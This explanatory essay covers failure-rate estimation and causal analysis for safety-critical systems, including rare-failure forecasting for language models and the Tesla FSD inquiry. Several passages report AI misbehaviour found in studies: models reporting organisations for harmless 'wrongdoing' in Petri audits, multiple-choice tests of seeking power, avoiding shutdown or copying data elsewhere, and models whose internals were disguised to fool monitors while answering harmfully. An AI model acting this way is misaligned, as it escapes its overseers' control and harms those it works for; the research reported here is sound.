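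A tester with a fixed budget must choose between many queries from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. Jones and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they assumed cost 10 to 100 times as much, and tried to predict from a small sample which would find the more dangerous query. Their predictions were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Where the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the predictions were right 79% of the time.

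More elaborate tools test models over whole conversations. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, the user describes a situation in ordinary language, an "auditor" model plays the people and software in it over many turns, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts. In Anthropic's trial on 14 models, some tried to report an organisation for wrongdoing even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Whether they did so depended partly on how much autonomy the instructions gave them. This finding is more useful than a list of transcripts in which models misbehaved, because developers can recognise this condition in advance and control it.

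Testers can also use an optimiser, which repeatedly changes a prompt to make the unwanted behaviour more likely. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimiser can find failures too rare to ever come up in practice, and can miss others by changing the wrong part of the input. So finding a failure this way proves that it is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is, and the model may still be unsafe if the optimiser finds none.

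### Tesla's driver assistance in reduced visibility

Regulators usually have to work from accidents that have already happened. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires human supervision. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that four crashes prompted the evaluation. NHTSA set out to assess how FSD detects and responds to reduced visibility, whether there had been similar crashes, and whether Tesla's updates had changed anything.

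Tesla's FSD relies on cameras and has a "degradation detection" function that should detect when their visibility is poor and alert the driver. At the end of the evaluation, NHTSA wrote that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired visibility, such as glare and airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a further finding that FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

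The agency therefore upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026 (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The analysis focuses on whether the system can detect the degradation and alert the driver with enough time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports nine incidents, one of them fatal, and six more crashes that the agency was still examining. Tesla's own analysis indicated that a later software update might have affected three of the nine.

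NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), shows that the agency was still collecting evidence in July 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after a crash on 13 October 2026, describes the investigation as ongoing and covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. Its timeline lists no recall or closure in the case.

NHTSA's concern is largely a conditional specification. NHTSA names a condition (reduced visibility) and two failure modes (failing to detect and failing to alert in time), but apart from the loss of camera performance, it does not explain what goes wrong inside the software. This was enough to open an investigation and tell Tesla what to look into. The case also shows a difficulty in keeping a system out of a dangerous condition. If the system itself has to recognise the condition, that recognition can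 fail too, and this is the possible failure NHTSA is investigating.

Calculating a crash rate from these nine crashes requires knowing how many miles FSD drove in reduced visibility. If the agency had also found 91 comparable crashes in clear weather, 9% of the crashes would have happened in reduced visibility. If 1% of FSD's miles were driven in those conditions, crashes would be about ten times as frequent per mile as in clear weather. If the share were 9%, the two crash rates would be the same. The crash count may also be too low, because NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's internal data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

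### From conditions to a failure rate

The calculation for unlit roads works with any number of conditions. If an analyst divides all use of a system into conditions C₁, C₂ and so on, the overall failure rate is

P(F) = Σ P(Cᵢ) · P(F | Cᵢ)

Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 0.001 of the people it encounters by day and 0.01 of those it encounters by night, and that 20% of encounters happen at night. Then

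P(F) = 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0008 + 0.002 = 0.0028

or 28 misses in 10,000 encounters. Twenty of these happen at night, although only a fifth of the encounters do. Halving the night-time miss rate would bring the total down to 0.0018, while halving the daytime rate would bring it down only to 0.0024. To get from a miss rate to a risk of injury, the analyst also needs to know how often a miss leads to a collision and how bad the collisions are.

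The conditions must not overlap and must cover every circumstance. An analyst who lists "night" and "rain" as separate entries counts rainy nights twice, so the list needs four entries: dry day, rainy day, dry night and rainy night. It also needs an "everything else" entry if some circumstances fit none of the others.

With this sum, testers can choose how often to test each condition. If they drove at random, only a fifth of their encounters would be at night, but they can run half of their tests at night and still give night a weight of 0.2 in the sum. Importance sampling is a more general version of this method, in which the tester makes dangerous inputs more common and gives each one a lower weight to compensate. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes it as a way to estimate failure probabilities close to zero.

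A failure that always happens under its conditions can also be included in the sum because, as Schäbe argues, the conditions occur at random. Suppose the detector misses every person in dark clothing on an unlit road. P(F | C) is then 1, so the defect adds P(C) to the overall miss rate. If one encounter in 5,000 is of this kind, that addition is 0.0002.

Schäbe is nevertheless pessimistic about calculating such probabilities. He writes that nobody has described systematic failures with probabilistic models because nobody knows how, and that such models do not work for some of these failures. He distinguishes influences that change a probability, such as a heavier load on a mechanical part, from influences that leave no meaningful probability. His examples of the second kind include a hacker and the high voltage of a railway's power supply, which makes equipment that cannot withstand it fail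 immediately.

The voltage example seems to fit the sum, with P(F | C) equal to 1 and an exposure that someone has to determine. The hacker is a harder case because, with deliberate attacks, P(C) rises precisely when P(F | C) is high. The sum is still valid for any given month, but its exposures depend on what attackers have discovered.

### How far counting can go

Both kinds of quantity in the sum have to come from data, and rare failures need a lot of it. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

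(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 100 encounters without a miss, the tester can therefore claim only that the miss rate is probably below 3%. The detector in the example, which misses 28 people in 10,000, would get through 100 encounters without a miss about three times out of four. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

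Collecting three million trials may be feasible. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each meet 100 pedestrians a day would do it in a month, provided that somebody can tell when the detector has missed a person. But the trials have to be independent. Thirty video frames of the same pedestrian are closer to one trial than to thirty, and replaying a saved image adds no trials.

Testing a known condition directly can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to bound its risk. Suppose a condition holds in one encounter in 100,000. If testers produce it 300 times on a test track and see no misses, they can put the miss rate under that condition below 1%, and its contribution to the overall miss rate below one in ten million. Bounding that contribution by driving at random would take about 30 million encounters. But this reduction applies only to conditions that testers have identified. Showing that the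 miss rate in the other 99,999 of every 100,000 encounters is below one in a million still takes about three million trials.

Testing an aircraft long enough to show that it is as safe as designers intend is impractical. Designers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, and would still take 34 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded from calculations of this kind that nobody can measure such reliability statistically. They also rejected two alternatives. Extrapolating from the falling rate of failures as programmers remove bugs also takes far too long at this level of reliability. Combining several versions of a program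 helps only if their failures are independent, which itself needs proof.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts with a degree of belief in each possible failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. Suppose the analyst begins with no idea of the failure rate λ and treats all values as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the updated belief has the density t·e^(−λt), and the probability of surviving another t hours is

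∫ t·e^(−λt) · e^(−λt) dλ = t / 2t = 1/2

where the integral runs over all λ from zero upwards. A thousand hours without a failure thus give an even chance of another thousand. Someone who wants to be confident about a billion hours needs either a test of about that length or strong reasons to trust the software before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini considered where such reasons might come from, including mathematical proof and the quality of the development process, and doubted that they could support claims this extreme. They did not argue that the software was unreliable, only that nobody could know it was reliable enough.

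### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A similar problem arises in testing language models. Jones and colleagues note that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A test of 1,000 queries without a failure puts the failure rate below about 0.3%, which still allows millions of failures a day.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues therefore try to learn how likely a query is to produce a harmful answer, rather than only whether it did. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, which is P(F | C) where C is a single query. They can calculate it from the model's next-word probabilities or estimate it by repeating the query many times, and neither method requires looking at the weights.

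Small elicitation probabilities add up over many queries. If 10,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%. But much of the danger usually comes from the few worst queries, and a small test may not include any as bad as those that will occur in use. Jones and colleagues therefore study how fast the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of queries grows.

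Their method rests on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. If Q(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

log(1/n) = a · Q(n) + b

for some constants a and b. They estimate the constants from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

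Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same proportion. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. Another fall of a third gives about 2.67 for the worst query in 10,000, a probability of about 1 in 460. One more gives about 1.78 for the worst in 100,000, or about 1 in 60. A developer who tested 1,000 queries and found no elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000 would still have reason to worry about a release that receives 100,000 queries.

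Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against a much larger set of queries that they had held out. In the main experiment, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, for ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low, and so would give a developer false confidence, in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72%.

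The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the simpler method. If 72% of the forecasts were off by a factor of ten at most, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. These errors were small in absolute terms because the true probabilities were mostly tiny, but a developer cannot tell in advance which forecasts will be far off.

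Most of these results concern the probability that the model produces one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of saying the same thing. In a smaller and more realistic test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether they contained a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Forecasts of the worst query's probability of producing such an answer were off by 0.17 on average. In 75% of cases, they were correct about whether that probability would exceed one half.

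They also studied misbehaviour that nobody had asked for, using multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy important information elsewhere. They varied the model's standing instructions, such as "you are a health assistant", to see which made it choose that option. The average error for the worst instructions was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They point out that a model may behave differently in open-ended work than in a multiple-choice test.

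This approach gets around the 3/n bound by assuming a shape for the tail, the distribution of the most dangerous queries. If a release brings in a kind of query that is very dangerous but too rare to appear among the 1,000 in the test, it won't affect the ten highest scores, and the line will miss it. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too, because checking the assumption at the scale where it matters most requires a test of that size. Jones and colleagues checked it on sets of queries up to a thousand times larger than the test, but not on real deployments, which would be too expensive to simulate. They expect the same line to continue to billions of queries, but found that their forecasts in the red-teaming experiment tended to be slightly too high, and that the excess grew the further they extrapolated.

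Jones and colleagues also assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as queries in the test, and they did not study what happens when this is false. They suggest building tests from past usage and continuing to track the highest elicitation probability after release, so developers can update the forecast as new queries arrive. This would help with gradual changes in what people ask, but less with attackers, who, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, may adapt their queries to the model.

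## The case for requiring a mechanism

A failure rate describes the tests or use in which it was measured. Applying it to a new product, or to ten years of use after six weeks of testing, means assuming that whatever caused the failures will keep causing them equally often. Some engineers argue that defending this assumption requires knowing the failure mechanism, the process that leads to the failure. Engineers in electronics have debated this since the early 1960s, and the debate has produced figures.

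### Failure rates from a handbook

Engineers have used a US military handbook, MIL-HDBK-217, to predict the reliability of electronic equipment since the 1960s. They look up a base failure rate for each part, multiply it by factors for the conditions of use, and add up the parts. For one common type of transistor, the formula is

λ = λ_b · π_T · π_R · π_S · π_Q · π_E

where λ_b is the base rate and the other factors stand for temperature, power rating, voltage stress, quality and environment. This is a conditional specification, and its numbers come from curves that the handbook's compilers fitted to records of past failures.

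The records became outdated as the technology changed. Peter, Das and Pecht (2015), in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, recount that when engineers extended the handbook's model for 4K memory chips to 64K chips, it predicted a failure every 13 seconds on average. Pandian, Das and colleagues (2017), in *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications*, cite a US Army survey in which the predicted time between failures was 1.2 to 218 times the actual time. At Tandem Computers, by contrast, machines in the field ran 1.5 to 5 times longer between failures than the handbook predicted. Because the errors went in both directions, users could not fix the predictions by adding a safety margin.

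Peter and colleagues object most to the assumption that each part has a constant failure rate. It implies that a transistor that has run for ten years is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one, which cannot be right for anything that wears out. They also criticise the environment factor, which distinguishes broad categories such as "ground mobile" but not vibration from humidity. The quality factor depends heavily on the user's judgement. Pandian and colleagues describe a comparison for an airborne radar in which the quality factor ranged from 0.25 to 10, enough to turn a pessimistic prediction into an optimistic one.

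The alternative, physics of failure, derives a part's lifetime from processes such as fatigue and corrosion. The analyst lists the mechanisms that could destroy the part and where each would act, chooses a mathematical model for each one, and enters the part's materials, dimensions and expected stresses. The result is a distribution of times to failure, which can show failure becoming more likely as the part ages.

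The evidence against MIL-HDBK-217 is stronger than the evidence for physics of failure. Das and Pecht contributed to both critiques, and Pecht has helped develop physics-of-failure models, although two US Army analysts reached a similar conclusion with Das (Jais, Werner and Das, in *Reliability Predictions*). The Army survey covered only predictions from the handbook and its descendants, so it does not show that physics of failure would have done better on the same equipment. Some of the handbook's errors came from old data and would have been smaller with newer data.

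Handbooks remain popular partly because they need little information. In *Embedded Readout Electronics R&D for the Large PMTs in the JUNO Experiment* (2020), physicists building electronics for a neutrino detector used MIL-HDBK-217 as their baseline, even though they knew that its results were too pessimistic for some modern chips and that it had no models for surface-mounted parts.

### Working out a lifetime from a mechanism

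Many of the processes that destroy a chip go faster when it is hot. For a process of this kind, the Arrhenius equation relates the chip's lifetime L to its absolute temperature T:

L = A · e^(Eₐ / kT)

Here A is a constant for the part, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and Eₐ is the activation energy, the energy barrier that the process has to overcome. Dividing the lifetime in normal use by the lifetime in a hot test removes A and leaves the acceleration factor, the number of hours of use that one hour of testing represents:

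AF = e^[(Eₐ / k) · (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Texas Instruments gives an example with a test at 150 °C (423 K), use at 65 °C (338 K) and an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts (eV). The difference between 1/338 and 1/423 is about 0.000595, and multiplying it by 0.7 / 0.0000862 gives 4.83. Since e^4.83 is about 125, a 1,000-hour test represents 125,000 hours of use, or 14 years.

The activation energy depends on the mechanism. Among the values that Pandian and colleagues list are 0.3 to 0.4 eV for breakdown of the thin insulating layer in a transistor and 1 eV for migration of the metal in a chip's wiring. With the same two temperatures, the factor changes enormously:

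| Activation energy | Hours of use per test hour | What a 1,000-hour test represents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 8 | 11 months |
| 0.7 eV | 125 | 14 years |
| 1.0 eV | 990 | 113 years |

An engineer who does not know which mechanism will destroy the chip therefore cannot interpret the test result. The popular rule that every extra 10 °C halves the life of electronics also depends on the mechanism. Electronics Cooling (2017) derives the rule for an activation energy of 0.8 eV and temperatures of roughly 75 to 125 °C, and it is wrong for mechanisms with very different activation energies.

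Knowing the mechanism also helps when failures are too rare to count in a reasonable time. In *Details of Reliability Calculations*, Analog Devices multiplies the number of chips tested by the hours of testing and by the acceleration factor, which is 77 for a test at 125 °C and use at 55 °C. If 1,000 chips survive 1,000 hours, the test counts as 77 million hours of use. The 3/n bound then puts the failure rate below about 39 per billion hours, whereas without the factor the same test could only put it below 3,000. But if the true activation energy is 0.3 eV, the factor is about 6.5 and the bound rises to roughly 460.

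Analysts of learned systems have no comparable law. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated from a small test to a much larger scale to forecast the most dangerous queries, but the line they used comes from the statistics of extreme values, not from an account of how a model produces a harmful answer.

### From training data to hazard

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call the modelling of causal dependencies between faults and failures the "underlying science" of traditional safety analysis. As far as they know, nobody has proposed an equivalent for frontier AI models, which developers mostly assess by testing their capabilities. For narrower systems, such as a pedestrian detector, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes a chain of causes from the training data to an unsafe action.

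The chain starts with a limitation in the detector network's training data or design. For example, the developers may have included too few night scenes, or the roads may have changed since they collected the data. This limitation leaves the trained network with an insufficiency, such as an inability to generalise to dark scenes. The insufficiency has no effect until the car meets a triggering condition, here an unlit road with someone on it. The network then produces an erroneous output by reporting that no one is there.

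Other software may still catch the error, by comparing the camera's results with radar or noticing that a person who was there a moment ago has disappeared. Burton counts a safety-related failure only when this later processing does not compensate for the error, so that the system as a whole can take an unsafe action. The chain reaches the hazard if the car continues towards the pedestrian.

Burton divides the evidence for a system's safety into four categories. The most direct is the measured failure rate, the share of test inputs, within the intended conditions, on which the system breaks its safety requirements. He regards this as a proxy because nobody knows exactly how often each input will occur on real roads. He also thinks gaining confidence in the estimate requires a better understanding of the causes, types and distribution of errors.

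A further category therefore covers the insufficiencies themselves, including tests of how errors are distributed and how robust the network is to small changes in its input. Suppose the detector misses people in 1% of video frames, and misses are dangerous only when five occur in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance that five given frames are all misses is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But if the detector misses the same one person in 100 in every frame, the error rate per frame is still 1%, and the danger arises with one person in 100.

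Another category is measures that work during operation, such as the comparison with radar. Burton wants developers to show what share of each class of error these measures catch. For example, radar might catch nearly all misses caused by darkness but none of those where a parked van hides the person from both sensors. An average over the two classes would be wrong wherever the mix of misses was different. The last category is changes to the design, such as collecting better training data or restricting where the system operates. Developers repeat the measurements after making these changes.

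Burton argues that these kinds of evidence support one another and so reduce the "leap of faith" from test results to real performance. He illustrates this with a table of errors, causes and remedies for a pedestrian detector, but does not test whether assessments based on the model predict failures better.

His model is also less mechanistic than it may sound, because it names steps between the training data and the hazard but leaves the step inside the network largely unexplained. An insufficiency such as "lack of generalization" hardly explains what the network computes, and he notes that methods for inspecting a network may not directly measure the properties that lead to errors. Engineers can support several of the links in the chain with difference-making claims, for instance by adding night scenes to the training data and finding that the detector misses fewer people.

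### Arguing from root causes

A more demanding kind of explanation appears in work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a root-cause argument. Whoever makes this argument reports the observed failures, lists competing hypotheses about their cause, and runs tests to decide between them. They then show that a mitigation removes the hazard and that the developers have deployed it.

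In one example, an AI-based risk management system keeps crashing after long use. Engineers suspect a memory leak (software failing to release memory it no longer needs), corrupted user data or overheating. They confirm the memory leak and update the module that manages memory, and the crashes stop.

The last step supports the difference-making claim that the update stopped the crashes. It supports the mechanistic claim less well, because installing an update may also restart the computer or clear corrupted data. To establish that the leak caused the crashes, the engineers would need a test for which the hypotheses predict different results. They could watch memory use in the hours before a crash, or run the old software with clean data on a cooled machine. If the software still crashed, they could rule out the other two explanations.

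A test helps more to choose between hypotheses when their predictions differ more. Suppose engineers think that low contrast and motion blur are equally likely explanations for the detector's misses. Low contrast would make the detector miss a motionless person in a dark coat 90% of the time, and blur would do so 10% of the time. A single miss makes low contrast nine times as likely as blur. If the person were walking and both hypotheses predicted a miss 90% of the time, a miss would not help to choose between them.

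Safety arguments based on mechanistic evidence seem to be less common than those based on testing. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, most of them on safety cases for AI. They list 42 that explicitly use test results and similar observations of behaviour as evidence, but only six that explicitly use mechanistic evidence.

### What a mechanism adds

A mechanism can suggest failure conditions that nobody has tested. Because heat speeds up many processes in chips, engineers test chips in ovens. But the reference page *Activation Energy* explains that some mechanisms have a negative activation energy and speed up in the cold. One is hot carrier injection, in which energetic electrons damage a transistor. An engineer who knows about it will also test chips in the cold. Similarly, if a pedestrian detector relies on contrast, it may miss someone in white clothing on a snowy street at noon.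 A tester who knew only that the detector fails on unlit roads would have no reason to try this.

Requiring a mechanism can also separate different faults that share a condition. Peter and colleagues point out that the reliability of electronics often depends more on how much the temperature changes than on how high it is. Solder joints, for instance, rarely seem to fail from steady heat alone, but repeated heating and cooling cracks them. A handbook's temperature factor suggests that cooler electronics last longer, but a fan that switches on and off could lower a circuit board's average temperature and still shorten its life. The engineer needs to know whether steady heat or repeated temperature change is causing the damage, and "hot equipment" describes both.

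Knowing the mechanism can also help engineers decide what to repair. In Burton's table, a detector may miss people because it is sensitive to small changes in the image or because it generalises poorly. He suggests training the network on deliberately altered images for the first problem, and using a more balanced training set and a comparison with other sensors for the second. Developers who know only how often the detector misses people cannot tell which remedy to try first. They could try each one and count the misses again, but this takes a lot of work when every attempt means retraining the network and repeating the tests.

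Finally, a mechanism helps people decide when an old result no longer applies. *Failure Analysis and Field Failures* (2007) describes a control board that failed because a small computer chip was damaged. Investigators traced the damage to electrical discharges inside the chip, possibly set off by a strong disturbance nearby, and the problem was solved. To predict the reliability of a similar new board, engineers had to remove these failures from the old board's record. If 40 of 100 failures had this cause, the predicted rate would fall by 40%. Someone who knew only the old board's overall failure rate would have had to use a figure that was too high or start counting again.

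### Objections

Accidents can happen even when no component has failed. Suppose a car's specification gives the detector 0.5 seconds to report a pedestrian, the planning software 0.5 seconds to confirm the report and the brakes 0.3 seconds to respond. At 50 km/h, the car travels 18 metres before it begins to slow down. If someone steps out 15 metres ahead, the car hits them even though every component has met its requirement. An analyst who looked for a failure mechanism in each component would find none. Physics of failure has the same weakness. Peter and colleagues cite two surveys in which faulty parts caused only 22% and 16% of failures in electronic systems, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to combine models of single mechanisms into a prediction for a complex system.

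The reply is that a mechanism does not have to be inside a component. The three delays add up and lead to the collision, and an engineer can describe, test and shorten that process. Leveson and Thomas ask for this kind of explanation in the loss scenarios of STPA, their hazard analysis method. The objection does show that a complete account of the detector's network would not be enough to establish that the car is safe.

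Critics of interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network compute, argue that its explanations depend on context. An explanation of one network may not apply to another with a different architecture. Even in the same network, the parts may stop being a good guide to behaviour when developers connect it to new tools. Future AI systems might also redesign themselves. Within a single network, many different patterns of internal activity can produce the same behaviour. Experimenters have disguised a model's internal activity so that monitors judged it harmless while the model continued to give harmful answers. They have also removed parts of a network and found that later parts made up for much of the loss.

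Proponents of requiring a mechanism can answer that explanations exist at several levels, and that some survive a change of architecture. If the detector misses people because the camera's exposure is too long, a new network will receive the same blurred images. If the problem is a pattern of activity in one layer, developers have to state which network the explanation covers and check it again after every major change. A measured failure rate needs the same qualification, since it also applies to a particular network in a particular setting. This answer is weaker for a system that might be hiding its goals, because the relevant explanation may exist only at the level of the network's internals.

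A plausible mechanism can also be false, and a false one can be worse than none because people trust it. Manufacturers disagree even about the Arrhenius equation. All About Circuits reports that Texas Instruments calls it "remarkably accurate", while Linear Technology calls it "a deliberate lie" when people use it to predict how voltage references (components that supply a stable voltage) age. One such component typically drifts by 120 parts per million in 1,000 hours at 130 °C. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the equation predicts a drift nearly 800 times smaller at 30 °C, less than 0.2 parts per million, which an engineer who trusted the equation would consider negligible.

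A prediction can be wrong even when the mechanism behind it is real. Suppose that at 150 °C one process (activation energy 1.0 eV) would destroy a chip in 1,000 hours and another (0.3 eV) would take 10,000 hours. Engineers testing at 150 °C see only the faster process, and from it they predict a lifetime of 113 years at 65 °C. But the other process is much less sensitive to temperature, and at 65 °C it destroys the chip after about nine years. Pandian and colleagues therefore say that accelerated tests generally require the same mechanism to dominate in the test and in use.

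This kind of mistake is easier to make with neural networks, because people can tell a convincing story about almost any failure. Lee and colleagues warn that reasoning from a failure back to its most likely explanation is prone to confirmation bias unless someone checks the explanation in another way.

Proposed mechanisms can be false, so they need to be tested. Engineers estimate an activation energy by making chips fail at several temperatures and plotting the logarithm of the median lifetime against 1/T. If one Arrhenius process is responsible, the points lie on a straight line, and a bend indicates that another process has taken over. Engineers can also open chips that failed in the field and check that the damage matches the proposed mechanism. For learned systems, Lee and colleagues want developers to test a mitigation after explaining a failure, and Burton expects measured failure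 rates and causal understanding to support each other. The demand for a mechanism is most convincing when the explanation predicts the results of further tests and those tests are carried out.

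## Causal explanations that leave the mechanism out

A city that switches its street lamps on and off can establish that darkness makes a detector miss pedestrians without knowing anything about the network inside the detector. Some philosophers and computer scientists regard findings like this as causal claims in their own right, even before anyone finds the mechanism. They have also worked out what it means for a condition to have caused a particular crash, which can't be determined from a failure rate.

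### Conditions as causes

The philosopher J. L. Mackie noticed that what people call "the cause" is rarely enough on its own to produce the effect. The course notes *Regularity theories of causation* (2010) discuss his example of a short circuit that burns down a house. The fire also needed flammable material, oxygen and the absence of a sprinkler, and other houses burn down without any short circuit. But these particular conditions would not have produced a fire without the short circuit. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect.

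For the pedestrian detector, a list of such sets might begin like this, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

miss ⟺ (unlit road ∧ dark clothing ∧ no reflector) ∨ (parked van in the way) ∨ …

An unlit road is not enough to produce a miss, nor is it necessary, since a van can produce one at noon. But the other two conditions in the first bracket would not produce a miss without the unlit road, so it counts as a cause of the misses that occur when all three hold.

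Mackie's account belongs to a tradition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* traces to David Hume. Hume held that a cause comes just before its effect, and that things like the cause are always followed by things like the effect. Such regularities can mislead, as they did with the headlights. If drivers always use headlights in the dark and never by day, "headlights on, dark clothing, no reflector" is also followed by a miss every time, even if headlights have no effect on the detector. None of these conditions is redundant, so the formula gives no reason to prefer darkness to headlights as the cause.

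### Changing the condition

Other theories therefore define causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008). The philosopher James Woodward published an influential version, interventionism, in 2003. Roughly, X causes Y if there are background circumstances B in which some intervention on X would change Y or its probability. In Pearl's do-notation, this means that for some two values x and x′ of X

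P(Y | do(X = x), B) ≠ P(Y | do(X = x′), B)

Most of the difficulty lies in defining an intervention. It must take control of X away from whatever normally determines it, affect Y only through X, and not coincide with other causes of Y. Switching the lamps on alternate nights should qualify. It stops qualifying if the city announces the schedule and people leave their reflective vests at home on lit nights, because the announcement then affects the misses by a route other than the lighting. Lighting the lamps only at weekends would also fail, since different people are out walking then. A power cut that hits streets at random would qualify, because an intervention doesn't need a person to carry it out.

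This definition of an intervention uses causal words such as "affect", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy devotes a section to the charge that theories of this kind are circular. In *Methodology, ontology, and interventionism*, Woodward (2015) defends his account as a contribution to method, not as a theory of what causation ultimately is. This is acceptable for testers, who already know how a lamp switch works and use that knowledge to learn about a detector they don't understand.

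A bigger practical drawback is that the definition counts almost everything in view of the camera as a cause, since some change to almost any of it would alter the miss rate in some circumstances. Safety analysts still have to find out how much the miss rate changes and how often those circumstances arise.

### The cause of a particular event

After a crash, investigators want to know what caused it, and a claim about crashes in general may not tell them. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, distinguish general causality, which supports predictions, from actual causality, which concerns a single past event.

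The obvious test for whether something caused an event, asking whether the event would have happened without it, gives the wrong answer when there is a backup cause. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Her throw plainly broke the bottle, but it fails the test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown.

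Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with such cases by describing the situation in equations, one for each variable that depends on others. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the example becomes:

Suzy's rock hits = Suzy throws

Billy's rock hits = Billy throws ∧ not (Suzy's rock hits)

bottle breaks = Suzy's rock hits ∨ Billy's rock hits

In the version of their definition that Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if three things are true. Both X = x and φ happened. There is another value x′, and a set W of other variables, such that changing X to x′ while holding W at its actual values w would have prevented φ. And X contains nothing superfluous. The middle requirement is the important one, and in symbols it is

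[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

where the arrows mean "set to" and ¬ means "not".

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and cancel Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because cancelling it leaves the bottle broken no matter which other facts we hold fixed.

The definition treats two simultaneous causes differently, as parts of a single cause. If two arsonists each drop a match in a forest and either match would have been enough to set it on fire, the forest still burns when one match is removed. Only the pair of matches therefore meets the definition.

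### Explaining a crash by removing obstacles

Elimelech and colleagues applied these ideas to a simulated car that has to reach the end of a track full of round obstacles. A neural network, which the researchers treated as a black box, steers the car using a lidar scan of the track ahead. They took scenes in which the car crashed, removed some of the obstacles, ran the simulation again and noted whether the car crashed in the same way. They looked for the smallest sets of obstacles that would still produce the crash with all the others removed. These sets were small in the 32 crash scenes they tested, which had 6 to 15 obstacles each. Even in the scenes with 15 obstacles, the median size was three.

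Engineers can use such a set to reproduce the crash, but not to learn how to prevent it. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, therefore added a second kind of explanation. Let N be the set of all obstacles in the scene, and let c(S) be 1 if the car crashes in the original way when only the obstacles in S are on the track, and 0 otherwise.

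- S is a sufficient explanation if c(S) = 1 and no smaller set inside S has this property.
- R is a necessary explanation if c(N without R) = 0 and no smaller set inside R has this property.

The search for a sufficient explanation puts obstacles back on an empty track, while the search for a necessary one removes obstacles from the original scene.

In one example, a car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. An engineer who found only the first set might remove obstacle 3, expecting the car to get through, but it would still crash because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 together prevents the crash, even though those two on an otherwise empty track do not cause it.

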